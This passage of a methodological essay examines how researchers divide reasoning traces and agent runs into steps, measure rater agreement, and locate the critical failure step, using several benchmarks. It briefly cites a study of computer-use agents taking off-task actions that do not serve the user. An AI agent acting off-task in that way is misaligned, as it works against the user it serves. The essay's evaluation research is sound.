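The altered wording is easier to handle than the unstable boundaries. A program can remove the markers and compare what remains with the original, or the model can return only the positions of the cuts. Running the segmenter twice will reveal unstable boundaries, but somebody still has to decide which version is right. Wang and colleagues think a model trained specifically to divide traces would be ideal, but they didn't have one, so they settled for their punctuation rule.

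Their experiments don't show how well that rule works, because they tested their system, a panel of language models that looks for faults in reasoning, on two benchmarks whose steps were already marked, and kept those boundaries for scoring.

### Whether a finding survives a different rule

Researchers can also test whether their choice of rule matters by repeating the analysis with another. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, for a study that used blank lines to separate steps. They defend blank lines partly by citing PRM800K, an older dataset in which people labelled steps of mathematical solutions. They take the labelling to suggest that paragraph breaks often match people's sense of where one subgoal ends and the next begins. But the steps in PRM800K were already on separate lines, so the labels can't show where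 people would have put the breaks. Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for any rule is limited.

Their study measures how uncertain a model is about its next word, averaged over each step. It reports that good traces have few sudden jumps in uncertainty between neighbouring steps and a wide spread of uncertainty over the whole trace. To test each pattern, they sampled several traces per question, picked those with the highest and lowest values, and compared how often the picks were correct. They did this for three models on three mathematics contests, giving nine comparisons per pattern.

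The first check cut the traces every 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), regardless of meaning. The wide-spread pattern held in eight of the nine comparisons. In all nine, traces with many jumps had the same accuracy as traces with few. Gwak and colleagues count this as consistent with their finding, since they require only that traces with many jumps do no better.

More likely, almost no trace had any jumps. A change counts as a jump only if it lies more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. Among m numbers, none can lie more than √(m − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a trace needs at least 11 changes, and therefore 12 steps, to have a jump. With steps of 2,048 tokens, that takes more than 22,500 tokens. Shorter traces all have zero jumps, so the check can't distinguish between them.

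The second check started a new step at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The jumps pattern held in seven of nine comparisons, but the spread pattern held in only four, with two ties and three reversals. Gwak and colleagues describe the deviations as minor. Some are, because each contest has only 30 questions, so a single question moves accuracy by about three points. But in one reversal, traces with a wide spread scored 27% and those with a narrow spread scored 43%, a gap of about five questions. Each pattern therefore has support from only one of the two alternative rules.

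### Agreement on steps that someone else has drawn

Lee and colleagues report some of the highest agreement figures for reasoning traces. Their scheme has eight labels for what a step does, such as planning, reasoning, restating or reflecting, and fourteen for how an earlier step relates to a later one, for example as its premise or as a claim that the later step corrects.

Four of the paper's authors labelled the traces, with two working independently on each of the 31. One author had already divided all the traces into steps, and everyone used that division. Alpha was 0.885 for the step labels (1,657 steps) and 0.919 for the links (122,630 pairs of steps). The labellers discussed their disagreements only after the researchers had measured agreement, so discussion of these 31 traces didn't raise the figures.

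The result shows that people who know the scheme well can apply its labels consistently once the steps are fixed. Like the figure for categories in the dieting study, it doesn't show whether a second person would have divided the material the same way.

The shared division may have made the labelling easier. Under this scheme, a sentence is split only where its parts serve different functions, so when a labeller receives "Therefore, x should be 17" and "but I should double-check" as separate steps, part of the decision has already been made. Two people who started from the undivided text would have to notice the change of function themselves.

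One of the reported disagreements seems to come from how the text was divided into steps. In a single sentence, the model notes that Z is a midpoint and then, after a comma, proposes to work out X with the midpoint formula. One labeller chose reasoning and another chose planning. Both labels are defensible, since the sentence states a reason and announces the next step. If the sentence had been split at the comma, the two labellers might have agreed on both halves.

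The figure for links depends even more on how the trace is divided. A trace with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so cutting every step in two roughly quadruples the number of pairs to judge. If two people divide a trace differently, they judge different lists of pairs, so there is no direct way to calculate alpha for their links.

A fuller test would have two people separately divide the same sample of traces into steps, and would measure how closely their boundaries match before asking them to label a shared set of steps.

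### Labelling every step or finding the first wrong one

Once the step boundaries are set, raters still need to know which steps to judge. They can label every step as right or wrong, or look for the first wrong step and stop there.

The notebook trace contains an error that affects later steps before it is corrected. Two raters could divide the trace into its eight sentences, know that the first should have 84 instead of 74, and still disagree about which of the others are wrong, because "wrong" has several reasonable meanings.

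| What the rater asks about each sentence | Wrong sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from the question and the earlier sentences? | 1 | 7/8 |
| Is it true by itself? | 1 and 5 | 6/8 |
| Does it give the right amounts for this order? | 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 4/8 |
| Does it put an error into the final answer? | None | 8/8 |

The arithmetic in sentences 3 and 4 is correct but uses the wrong price. Sentence 5 adds the delivery charge correctly, but the total it gives is wrong. Under the last question, none of them counts as an error, because the trace later corrects the mistake and ends with the right answer.

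Marking only the first wrong step removes most of this disagreement. Raters using three of the four questions would mark sentence 1, and only a rater who forgives corrected errors would find no wrong step. This method also saves time, since raters don't have to work out how an early mistake affected later steps.

Labeling only the first error, however, discards a lot of information. Hard2Verify, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, has human labels for each step of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The solutions average about 9.3 steps, of which people marked about 3.9 as wrong, or roughly 780 wrong steps in total. First-error labels would keep at most 200 of those. They also don't record recovery, so the notebook trace would get the same label if it had never corrected itself.

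Raters who label every step must again decide whether to count inherited errors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the third step of a solution to a competition problem contains a false claim about the roots of a polynomial. The model that found the fault generated an explanation that the rest of the argument depends on this claim, but it listed only the third step as faulty. Another rater could reasonably list the dependent steps as well.

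Lee and colleagues separate errors that start in a step from errors it inherits from earlier steps. A rater can mark sentence 1 of the notebook trace as a new error and sentences 3, 4 and 5 as inherited. Anyone who uses the labels later can calculate either 7/8 or 4/8 without having the trace rated again.

Corrections need a rule too, because they are common in traces from reasoning models. Lee and colleagues used the links between steps to follow each error, with a language model judging which steps were wrong. They found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A rater who marks the first wrong step may therefore have marked a mistake that had no effect. If the purpose is to filter training data, discarding every trace with a wrong step would also remove many that reach the right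 answer.

Raters also can't rely on a trace's own corrections to locate its errors. According to the same automatic judge, 64% of the steps that traces explicitly corrected were already right, as were 84% of the replacements. "Wait" is therefore a reason to reread the previous step, but not proof that it was wrong.

Raters can also misgrade deliberately false statements. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption the writer expects to refute. A rater who asks whether each step is true by itself will fail the assumption and perhaps everything derived from it, even if the proof is valid. Lee and colleagues argue that raters should judge such steps by whether the assumption was sensible to try.

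### When the steps are fixed in advance

Some projects avoid the boundary problem by building the steps into the task. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on series of brain scans taken from the same patient over time. In one part of the benchmark, each case has six set questions that lead from finding an abnormality to an overall interpretation. Each answer is one step, so raters don't have to decide where steps begin and end.

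Two neuroradiologists independently graded model answers for ten tumour cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall agreement was 0.82, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps between scores more heavily. Agreement varied a lot between steps.

| Step | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Locating the main abnormality | 0.86 |
| Early change between scans | 0.79 |
| Nature of the change | 0.94 |
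| Course of the disease over time | 0.75 |
| Latest status | 0.65 |
| Final synthesis | 0.31 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the low figure for the final synthesis to the ambiguity of a task that combines many pieces of evidence. Whole-response scores have the same problem.

Other explanations are possible. Each coefficient comes from only ten answers, so one or two large disagreements could change it a lot. The models also did very badly on the last step, where the highest pass rate Lan and colleagues report for the full benchmark is 7.1%. If nearly all the answers got low grades, chance agreement would be high, and kappa could be low even if the two doctors' grades were close. One of the doctors also regraded the answers after the researchers had finalised the scoring rules, and the published figures use the new grades, so two people using the rules for the first time might agree less.

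The weak agreement on the last step matters because the benchmark counts a case as passed only if the model passes all six steps. A model that gets the first five steps right therefore passes or fails the case on the step where the two doctors agreed least. GPT-5-mini passed 24.5% of the individual steps, the highest share of any model, but passed none of the 70 cases.

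## Deciding what counts as one step in an agent run

Agent runs usually reach raters already divided, because the software that records a run writes a separate entry for each event. The entries cover messages from the user and the model, any reasoning the software saved, tool calls (requests to run a search, a program or another service), the results of those calls, and work that one agent delegates to another. The difficulty for raters is deciding which entries belong together as one step. Unlike with reasoning traces, they rarely have to find boundaries inside a block of text.

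Here is an invented run, in which a user wants to know whether Oslo or Bergen is warmer.

| Line | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the answer and wants it emailed to Kari |
| 2 | The model plans the task and requests both temperatures in one message |
| 3 | The weather service returns 14°C for Oslo |
| 4 | The request for Bergen times out |
| 5 | The model requests Bergen again |
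| 6 | The weather service returns 11°C for Bergen |
| 7 | The model asks an email agent to write to Kari |
| 8 | The email agent looks up Kari's address |
| 9 | The address book returns it |
| 10 | The email agent sends the message |
| 11 | The mail service confirms |
| 12 | The email agent reports that it has finished |
| 13 | The model tells the user that Oslo is warmer |

The run has between one and 13 units, depending on the rule.

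| Unit | Number | What a grade can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Any entry | 13 | Whether the entries made sense together |
| Message written by a model | 7 | Which of two calls in one message was wrong |
| Tool call with its result | 5, or 6 if delegating counts as a call | Faults in messages without a call, such as a false final answer |
| Thinking-action-response cycle | 5, two of them inside another | Which part of the cycle went wrong |
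| Delegated subtask | 1 | Anything outside the delegated work |
| Whole run | 1 | Where a fault occurred |

Papers differ in what they count as a step. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people grade each message the model wrote. *AgentLTL* (2026), a method for checking whether agents follow set procedures, counts each tool call and its result as one step. *OpenClawBench* (2026) defines a step as a cycle that combines the agent's thinking, its action and the response.

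The design of the tools also affects the number of steps. *HyperTool* (2026) points out that when each action is a single tool call, a task with k operations that depend on each other takes k steps. An agent that can write one script to do all of them might need only one step. Comparing the two agents' errors per step would mostly reflect this difference.

### What a counting rule has to settle

A tool result can be part of the same step as the call that produced it or a separate step. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a file format for agent runs, stores the model's message, reasoning, tool calls and results in one step. NVIDIA's *Module atif* describes software that converts recorded events to this format and attaches each result to the step that requested it. An earlier release of what appears to be the same software put results in a separate step and merged consecutive results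 into one step. Lines 3 and 4 would form their own step under the earlier rule but be part of line 2's step under the later one. A software update can therefore renumber the later steps of a run even though the agent did nothing differently.

Parallel calls can also be counted as one step or several. Line 2 contains two calls, and only one succeeded. *W&D* (2026), which studies research agents that make several calls at once, counts simultaneous calls as one step. This suits a rater judging the decision to make the calls. But if one call has the wrong city name, the rater has to give a single grade to a good call and a bad one. Grading the calls separately solves this, but the reasoning behind both then needs its own unit or has to appear as context for each call.

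Retries can change the score in either direction. If lines 2 to 6 count as one attempt to get the temperatures, it succeeded. If each request counts separately, one of the three failed, although the model did nothing wrong. Fan and colleagues label a step neutral when it meets an unavoidable outside failure, and wrong when the agent repeats a failed action without a real change of strategy. Raters can apply that rule only if each attempt is a separate step. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps the attempts separate but groups a suspicious step with nearby steps that use the same tool or repeat the same input, then passes the group to an automatic judge as a hint. Human raters could use the same grouping.

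When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's steps fall inside a step of the first. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes storing the second agent's run as a separate record in the same file, linked from the first agent's step. Each record has its own numbering, so a rater who writes "step 2" also has to name the agent. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises that only the calling agent should record the delegation. If both agents recorded it, raters would see the same event twice.

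When one step sits inside another, raters also need to know whether a fault in the inner step counts against the outer one. Suppose the email agent writes to the wrong Kari. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader that by default fails a step if anything inside it failed. Under that rule, the wrong email would fail line 10, the email agent's work and the whole run. This helps trace a failed run back to its cause, but adding up the failures at all levels would count one mistake three times.

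Finally, two raters can point to the same step but give it different numbers. Harbor's software rejects a run whose first step is numbered 0, whereas *AgentLTL* numbers tool calls from 0. Fan and colleagues also start at 0, but they number every message and grade only the model's, so the graded steps' numbers have gaps. Mismatched numbering matters most when raters name only the critical step, the one responsible for a failure, because every answer could be off by one. Recording each entry's unique identifier instead of its position avoids the problem.

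### A correct answer from mostly incorrect steps

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labelling agent runs step by step. The paper illustrates it with a run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A coordinator agent passes smaller questions to worker agents, which search for answers in cycles of thinking, acting and reading the response.

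| Row | Step | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator asks for notable American character actors | No |
| 2 | Worker answers Charlie Chaplin after four search cycles | No |
| 3 | Coordinator asks the same question again | No |
| 4 | Worker answers Marlon Brando after four more cycles | No |
| 5 | Coordinator asks who owns KWPW | Yes |
| 6 | Another worker answers Bill McCutcheon after two cycles | Yes |
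| 7 | Coordinator asks whether he is an actor | Yes |
| 8 | Worker's reasoning says "software engineer", but it answers yes | No |
| 9 | Final answer: Bill McCutcheon | Yes |

The final answer is right, so a rater who grades the whole run passes it. Only four of the nine rows are correct, but that share depends on how the rows group the work. Rows 2 and 4 each contain four wasted search cycles. If each cycle counts as a step, four of 15 steps are correct.

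| What counts as a step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whole run | 1/1 |
| Each row, with rows 1–4 merged as one failed attempt | 4/6 (67%) |
| Each row | 4/9 (44%) |
| Each row, with all search cycles in rows 2, 4 and 6 counted singly | 5/16 (31%) |
| Each row, with only the eight wasted cycles counted singly | 4/15 (27%) |
| Each delegated question with its reply | 1/4 (25%) |

These figures assume that each cycle gets the same label as its row and that a delegated question passes only if both the question and the reply are correct. Raters could agree with all nine original labels and still report any of these scores.

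Counting each cycle separately also makes the score depend on how long the worker kept searching. If it had used ten cycles for each wrong answer instead of four, the share in the fifth line of the table would fall from 4/15 to 4/27, though the coordinator and workers would have made the same mistakes. The assumption that every wasted cycle was wrong is also debatable, because Fan and colleagues' rule treats a reasonable search that turns up little as neutral. Some of the first four cycles might therefore not count as errors.

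In row 8, the worker's reasoning contradicts its answer, yet the answer leads the coordinator to the right result. A rater who grades the whole cycle will probably fail it, while one who looks only at the reply might pass it. No way of counting the rows fixes this, but grading the reasoning and the reply separately would let both raters record what they saw.

### Converting six formats into lists of steps

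Annotrace reads six run formats. It identifies a file's format by a marker that no other format uses, then converts the file into an ordered list of steps. Each step has an actor, a kind and a depth, which is the number of levels of delegation above it.

| Format | What arrives as a step | Can a step contain others? |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole messages | No |
| Chat messages | Messages, requests to tools and what the tools return | No |
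| Coordinator | The coordinator's decisions, workers' replies, their search cycles and the final output | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Calls to agents, models and tools | Yes |
| Langfuse | Agents' work, text generated by a model, tool use and other operations | Yes |
| LangSmith | Model calls, tool use, document retrieval and chains of these | Yes |

The conversion gives every run the same layout, but the size of a step still varies by format. The Who&When format divides a run into whole messages, while the chat format separates a tool call from its result. Huang and colleagues leave these differences visible and let users limit a question to certain kinds of step. A project that combines formats should do the same, or its scores will partly depend on which software recorded each run.

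Some workers' records hold all their thinking, searches and results in one text field, separated by tags. Annotrace uses the tags to recover the separate cycles. It then leaves any step that contains smaller steps unselected, so raters don't label the same work twice. The nine-row example seems to be a condensed view, since rows 2, 4 and 6 each have one label for several cycles. The tool's default would probably be closer to the 5/16 count.

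Leaving out the larger step prevents double counting but can hide a fault. Each search in the second set of four might look reasonable by itself, but the coordinator made a mistake by asking for them again. The label on row 3 captures this mistake because the coordinator's decision has its own row. In a format that records only the searches and the larger step that contains them, raters would need a separate question about that larger step.

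Huang and colleagues tested the conversion on 40 runs that an earlier project had divided into 235 thinking-action-response cycles. Annotrace reproduced all 235, so labels from the earlier project still attach to the right steps. The test shows that the two programs' divisions are compatible, but it didn't measure whether two people reading the raw runs would have chosen those cycles as units.

They also report a kappa of 0.82 between two language models that labelled the same six runs. The models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%). One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73, assuming the same chance agreement. Both models answered the same questions about steps that the software had already selected, so the kappa does not measure agreement between humans or agreement on what counts as one step.

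### What raters agreed on in larger projects

Fan and colleagues had two people independently label each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The raters agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. As in most of the reasoning-trace projects, they received runs already divided into steps. They could also see labels drafted by three language models, which may have raised their agreement.

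*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84 for three annotators. They decided whether each action served the user's task and, if it didn't, which of three kinds of misalignment it showed. One experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Because only one person chose which steps would be graded, the 0.84 doesn't measure agreement on that choice. Another person might have kept an empty click as evidence that the agent had misread the screen.

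MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, uses the whole run as its unit. Madvil and colleagues describe it as 14 failure types drawn from 200 runs. Three annotators independently labelled 15 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, presumably averaged over pairs, since Cohen's kappa compares two raters. This measures agreement on which failures occurred, not where. Two raters' labels would match if both recorded needless repetition in the HotpotQA run, even if one did so because of the repeated question and the other because of the eight searches.

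### TRAIL and the location of an error

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) also asked annotators to locate errors in *TRAIL*, a benchmark of 148 runs recorded with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. OpenTelemetry calls each recorded operation a "span", whereas in translation grading a span is a marked passage of text. Four annotators went through the model and tool operations in order. For each error, they recorded the operation, the type of error, the evidence and the severity. They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 operations.

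Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high, but their figures come from a review of existing labels. Reviewers changed about 25 of 444 operations (5.63%) in software-engineering runs and about 37 of 697 (5.31%) in web-research runs. A reviewer who leaves a label unchanged may agree with it or may have missed a problem. The figures therefore don't show how often two people starting from unlabelled runs would have found the same errors in the same places.

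The reviewed software runs averaged about 15 operations, compared with about 33 in the published benchmark. The reviewed web runs averaged about 21, compared with about 8 in the benchmark. Either the reviewed runs were unusual or the two counts included different kinds of operation.

In the software runs, the most common revisions involved "resource abuse", which includes repeated tool calls. This error is hard to attach to a single operation. If an agent runs the same search five times, a rater could mark the second search, the last one, or all four repeats.

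Even a single bad tool call can span two operations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats a model call that generates a response or requests a tool as one operation, and the tool's own work as another. When a model writes a malformed request, the mistake is in the model operation, but the error message appears in the tool operation.

Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's annotators were inconsistent within one run about which operation to mark for an error. The agent repeatedly tried to scroll down a page using invalid arguments. The annotators marked the tool operation in steps 4 and 5 but the model operation in steps 6 and 7, though the cause was the same. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and were testing its evaluation system on TRAIL, but the published labels support their point.

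The inconsistency affects anyone who uses TRAIL to test an automatic grader, because a predicted location counts as correct only if its identifier matches one the annotators marked. A grader that always marks the model operation as the error's location would be wrong in steps 4 and 5 and right in steps 6 and 7. Raters could avoid this by using separate fields for the operation that caused the error and the one where it became visible.

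## Naming the step at which an agent run failed

To repair an agent, developers need to know which step of a failed run to look at, and researchers need to know this to train and test automatic graders. Both often ask raters to name a single critical step. This can be harder than labelling every step as right or wrong, because a failed run usually contains several mistakes and researchers disagree about which should count.

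The following invented run shows the problem. A coding agent has to fix a web shop that charges some customers the wrong delivery fee. The fault is in the table of fees, but the agent blames the code that looks up postcodes. The last column below gives the share of attempts that would succeed if the agent continued many times from the end of each step.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards |
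|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 |
| 1–2 | Reads the complaint and the code | 0.60 |
| 3 | Decides that the postcode lookup is at fault | 0.55 |
| 4–6 | Studies the lookup | 0.55 |
| 7 | Rewrites the lookup and breaks it | 0.15 |
| 8 | Rereads the new code | 0.15 |
| 9 | Runs the tests, and one fails | 0.15 |
| 10–11 | Tries to work out why | 0.15 |
| 12 | Submits the broken code | 0 |

The failed test at step 9 is the first visible sign of the problem but not its cause, because running the test didn't make the agent any less likely to succeed.

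### Five definitions and three answers

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known definition. The paper introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. It calls a mistake "decisive" if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. In this test, the earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps change so that they are correct too. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest is the critical step. In the shop run, steps 3, 7 and 12 are all decisive, so the critical step is step 3.

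Because the test assumes that everything after the correction goes right, correcting almost any mistake would save the run, even a mistake that the agent later repaired without help. If the agent opened the wrong file at step 2, then noticed and closed it, the definition taken literally would make step 2 the critical step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in practice by having raters look for the most severe mistakes, but they admit that severity can be subjective.

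*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had raters work backwards from the failing test. The rater finds the step that produced the error, then the earlier decision that led to that step, and so on. The rater stops when the preceding steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure. The agent broke the lookup at step 7 because it had misdiagnosed the problem at step 3, so this method also gives step 3. But a rater who starts from the test that failed at step 9 could reasonably stop at step 7, since a careful rewrite would have passed that test without fixing the fees.

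Another approach is to find the step where the agent's chance of success falls the most. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call this the decisive step. In the shop run it is step 7, where the chance falls by 0.40. They also divide each fall by the chance at the start of the run to give each step a share of the loss: 8% for step 3, 67% for step 7 and 25% for step 12.

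*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the TraceElephant benchmark, defines the critical step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The shop agent could have undone its rewrite at any time before it submitted the code, so failure became inevitable only at step 12. Under a strict reading, the critical step would fall at or near the end of most coding runs, because an agent can undo almost any edit until it submits or runs out of steps.

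Chen and colleagues add a rule about agents' roles that can change which step counts as critical. If one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, misses it two steps later, the critical step is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. If a reviewing agent had approved the broken lookup at step 10, this rule would make step 10 the critical step, even though the coding agent could still have changed course before submitting. Raters would need to know which part of the definition takes priority.

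The fifth option is to name a set of steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a step if it contains an error that the agent never corrects and that contributes to the failure. Step 7 qualifies because the agent broke the lookup, and step 12 because the agent submitted it without dealing with the failed test. Step 3, the wrong diagnosis, is less clear. The definition covers hallucinations, wrong tool calls and failures to handle a tool's error, so step 3 counts only if the rater regards the diagnosis as a hallucination.

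| Definition | Answer for the shop run |
|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would lead to success | 3 |
| Start of the causal chain | 3 |
| Largest fall in the chance of success | 7 |
| Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | 12 |
| All contributing steps | 7, 12 and perhaps 3 |

Three raters could understand this run the same way and still name three different steps. Step 9 is not the failure step under any of the definitions, although a rater in a hurry would probably notice it first.

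### How well people agree on the critical step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, calculations and similar work. Three experts on AI agents divided up the runs. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the critical step, and explained their choice. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. When an agent had failed to find something on a website, for example, the expert had to visit the site to check whether the information was there.

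The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those together. These percentages measure doubt rather than disagreement, because only one expert labelled each run in the first round. Two confident experts could still have chosen different steps for the same run.

TraceElephant provides a more direct measure. Its experts labelled the 220 failed runs independently, and Chen and colleagues calculated agreement before any discussion. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Some gap is to be expected. Only one agent acts at each step, so raters who choose the same step also choose the same agent, but they can agree on the agent and still choose different steps.

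These raters had more information than those who labelled Who&When, because the Who&When logs include what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably locate the failure from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. In their tests of automatic graders, one grader found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

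Agreement was higher for *CodeTracer*, where two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. The raters were the paper's authors, and they had a correct solution to compare with and could run the code. Each also labelled every run of the same task, so they knew the tasks well. Given these advantages, the higher agreement doesn't show that tracing backwards is easier than judging when failure became inevitable.

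A rater naming a critical step has to decide which steps are wrong and which of those errors mattered. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, measured agreement on these two judgements separately in a pilot study before building a larger benchmark, TrajErrBench. The pilot used 50 failed runs (1,373 steps) from Who&When and another benchmark. Three computer science students independently checked every step and had to cite evidence for each error they marked.

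Fleiss's kappa was 0.538 for the three students' judgments of whether a step was wrong. Qi and colleagues counted only the errors that all three had marked, which left 381, or 7.6 per run. They set aside the 50 critical errors that the original benchmarks had already identified, and the students sorted the other 331 by what happened after each one.

| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
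|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It persisted until the end | 104 | 31.4% |
| The agent never repaired it, but nothing depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

An agent that miscounts four search results as two, for instance, does no harm if it never uses the number. Kappa for this second judgement was only 0.378, which makes sense because a rater has to search the rest of the run for a step that repairs the error or relies on it, and can easily miss one.

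The counts in the table are less certain than they look. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only if all three students agreed on it, yet the three groups add up to all 331 errors. The students can't have agreed on every error, because kappa was below 1. Someone must have settled the remaining labels another way, and the method used could have affected the size of each group.

In the pilot, much of the difficulty seemed to come from judging consequences. Two raters can find the same errors in the shop run and still disagree about whether the wrong diagnosis at step 3 was serious, or whether the agent would have recovered from it with better code.

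### Doubts about the Who&When labels

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. They gave three reasons, and more than one applied to some runs.

In nine runs, the agents made several separate attempts at the task. In one run, they first tried to find a web page by scrolling, then started again with a calendar, and later made two more attempts. Each attempt can have its own critical step. Naming the earliest critical step would pick a step in the first attempt, even though the agents abandoned that attempt and could still have succeeded with the second.

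In five runs, two agents shared the blame. During the calendar attempt, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the control was missing. A rater who can name only one agent has to decide whether giving a bad instruction is worse than responding badly to it.

In seven runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. These runs are the most worrying because the original experts had discussed their uncertain cases and checked one another's work.

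Uncertain labels can also change which automatic grader looks better. On the 14 uncertain runs, GPT-4o matched the label 24% of the time and GPT-5 only 7%. On the other 15 runs, GPT-5 led 53% to 44%. A single run counts for about seven percentage points, so the reversal could be chance. Ma and colleagues found the problem by comparing model answers with the labels, so they may have been quicker to doubt a label that the models had missed. That would make the models look worse on the uncertain runs.

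They conclude that people should test a suspected critical step by changing it and running the system again. Their method edits an instruction or plan at the suspected step, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue. It turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. It also confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes, leaving the rest undecided.

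One successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped, because agents don't do the same thing every time. The shop agent would succeed in 60% of attempts if it restarted just before step 3 with no correction. To show that correcting step 3 helped, a researcher would have to rerun the agent many times both with and without the correction.

### Restarting an agent at every stage of a run

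Shen and colleagues used repeated reruns much more extensively. They rebuilt the computer's state at many points in a failed run, let the agent continue from each point several times, and counted how often it succeeded. They call the estimated chance of success a prefix value, because it belongs to the part of the run up to that point. The last column of the shop example contains prefix values.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. To rebuild a state, the researchers repeated the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software, and they dropped the run if the results differed from the original. They first ran eight continuations from each point, with points mostly five or ten steps apart, and added more where the chance of success seemed to fall. Each continuation could use only as many steps as the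 original run had left at that point. A single run needed 331 continuations on average.

In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded after step 5 and none of 32 after step 6. Step 6 was only a file search, but the agent had just decided to look for the bug in the wrong part of the program. A human rater chose step 20 as the point of failure. Three of the four main language models that judged the run chose step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49.

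In 35 of the main agent's 47 failed runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit, and in most of the steps responsible the agent only read something. The shop run is unusual because it lost most of its chance of success at an edit. Raters who look for a visibly bad action will often miss the step where the agent adopted a bad idea.

Many runs also had no single large fall. Shen and colleagues classed 17 runs as "cliffs", in which one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and the other 30 as "erosion". When they simulated their procedure repeatedly on the estimated curves, it found the step with the largest fall only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Hundreds of restarts therefore don't reliably identify the critical step, which raters may also disagree about.

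Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more dependable. They define it as the earliest step from which they can be reasonably confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. They found such a point in all 47 runs, though finding one doesn't mean that failure was inevitable. In four runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came after the point of no return, and in two of those the point was step 0, before the agent had done anything.

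#### Where the language models put their labels

Shen and colleagues compared these values mostly with labels from language models. Four OpenAI models each read all 47 runs and looked for the earliest error. They named a step 162 times and found no mistake 26 times.

- In 107 cases (66%), the measured chance of success did not fall at the step they named.
- In 43 cases, the step came after the point of no return.
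- In only seven cases did the label match the largest fall.

The models also disagreed with one another. The two newest nearly always gave the same answer, but no other pair matched on more than 21 of 57 runs. Both of the newest also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. The results for a second, weaker agent were similar, with no fall at 63% of the labelled steps.

These results don't necessarily mean the models answered their question badly, because the instructions asked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure, and Shen and colleagues compared the answers with the largest fall in the chance of success. In the shop run, a model that correctly named step 3 would have missed the largest fall, at step 7. The paper also describes 132 of the labels (81%) as symptoms, but 44 of these did not come after the largest fall. It counts them as symptoms because the chance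 of success didn't drop at the labelled step.

Small falls are also hard to detect. The researchers generally used at least 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step. With exactly 16, they would measure no fall at step 3 of the shop run about 46% of the time, even though the true chance of success drops from 0.60 to 0.55. They would miss the fall at step 7 only about 1% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models rarely pick a step with a large fall, but it can't show that the steps they picked were harmless.

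#### What the one human rater did

One person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the failed runs and ten successful ones, without knowing which had failed. This rater was much less inclined than the newest models to find mistakes, and marked an error in only one of the ten successful runs. The rater found no mistake in seven of the failed runs and named a step in the other 23.

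Only ten of those 23 labels fell on steps with enough continuations to measure a change in the chance of success, apparently because the researchers had planned the restarts around the models' labels. The chance of success did not fall at five of the ten. With so few labels, the true share without a fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, even if the ten were a random sample.

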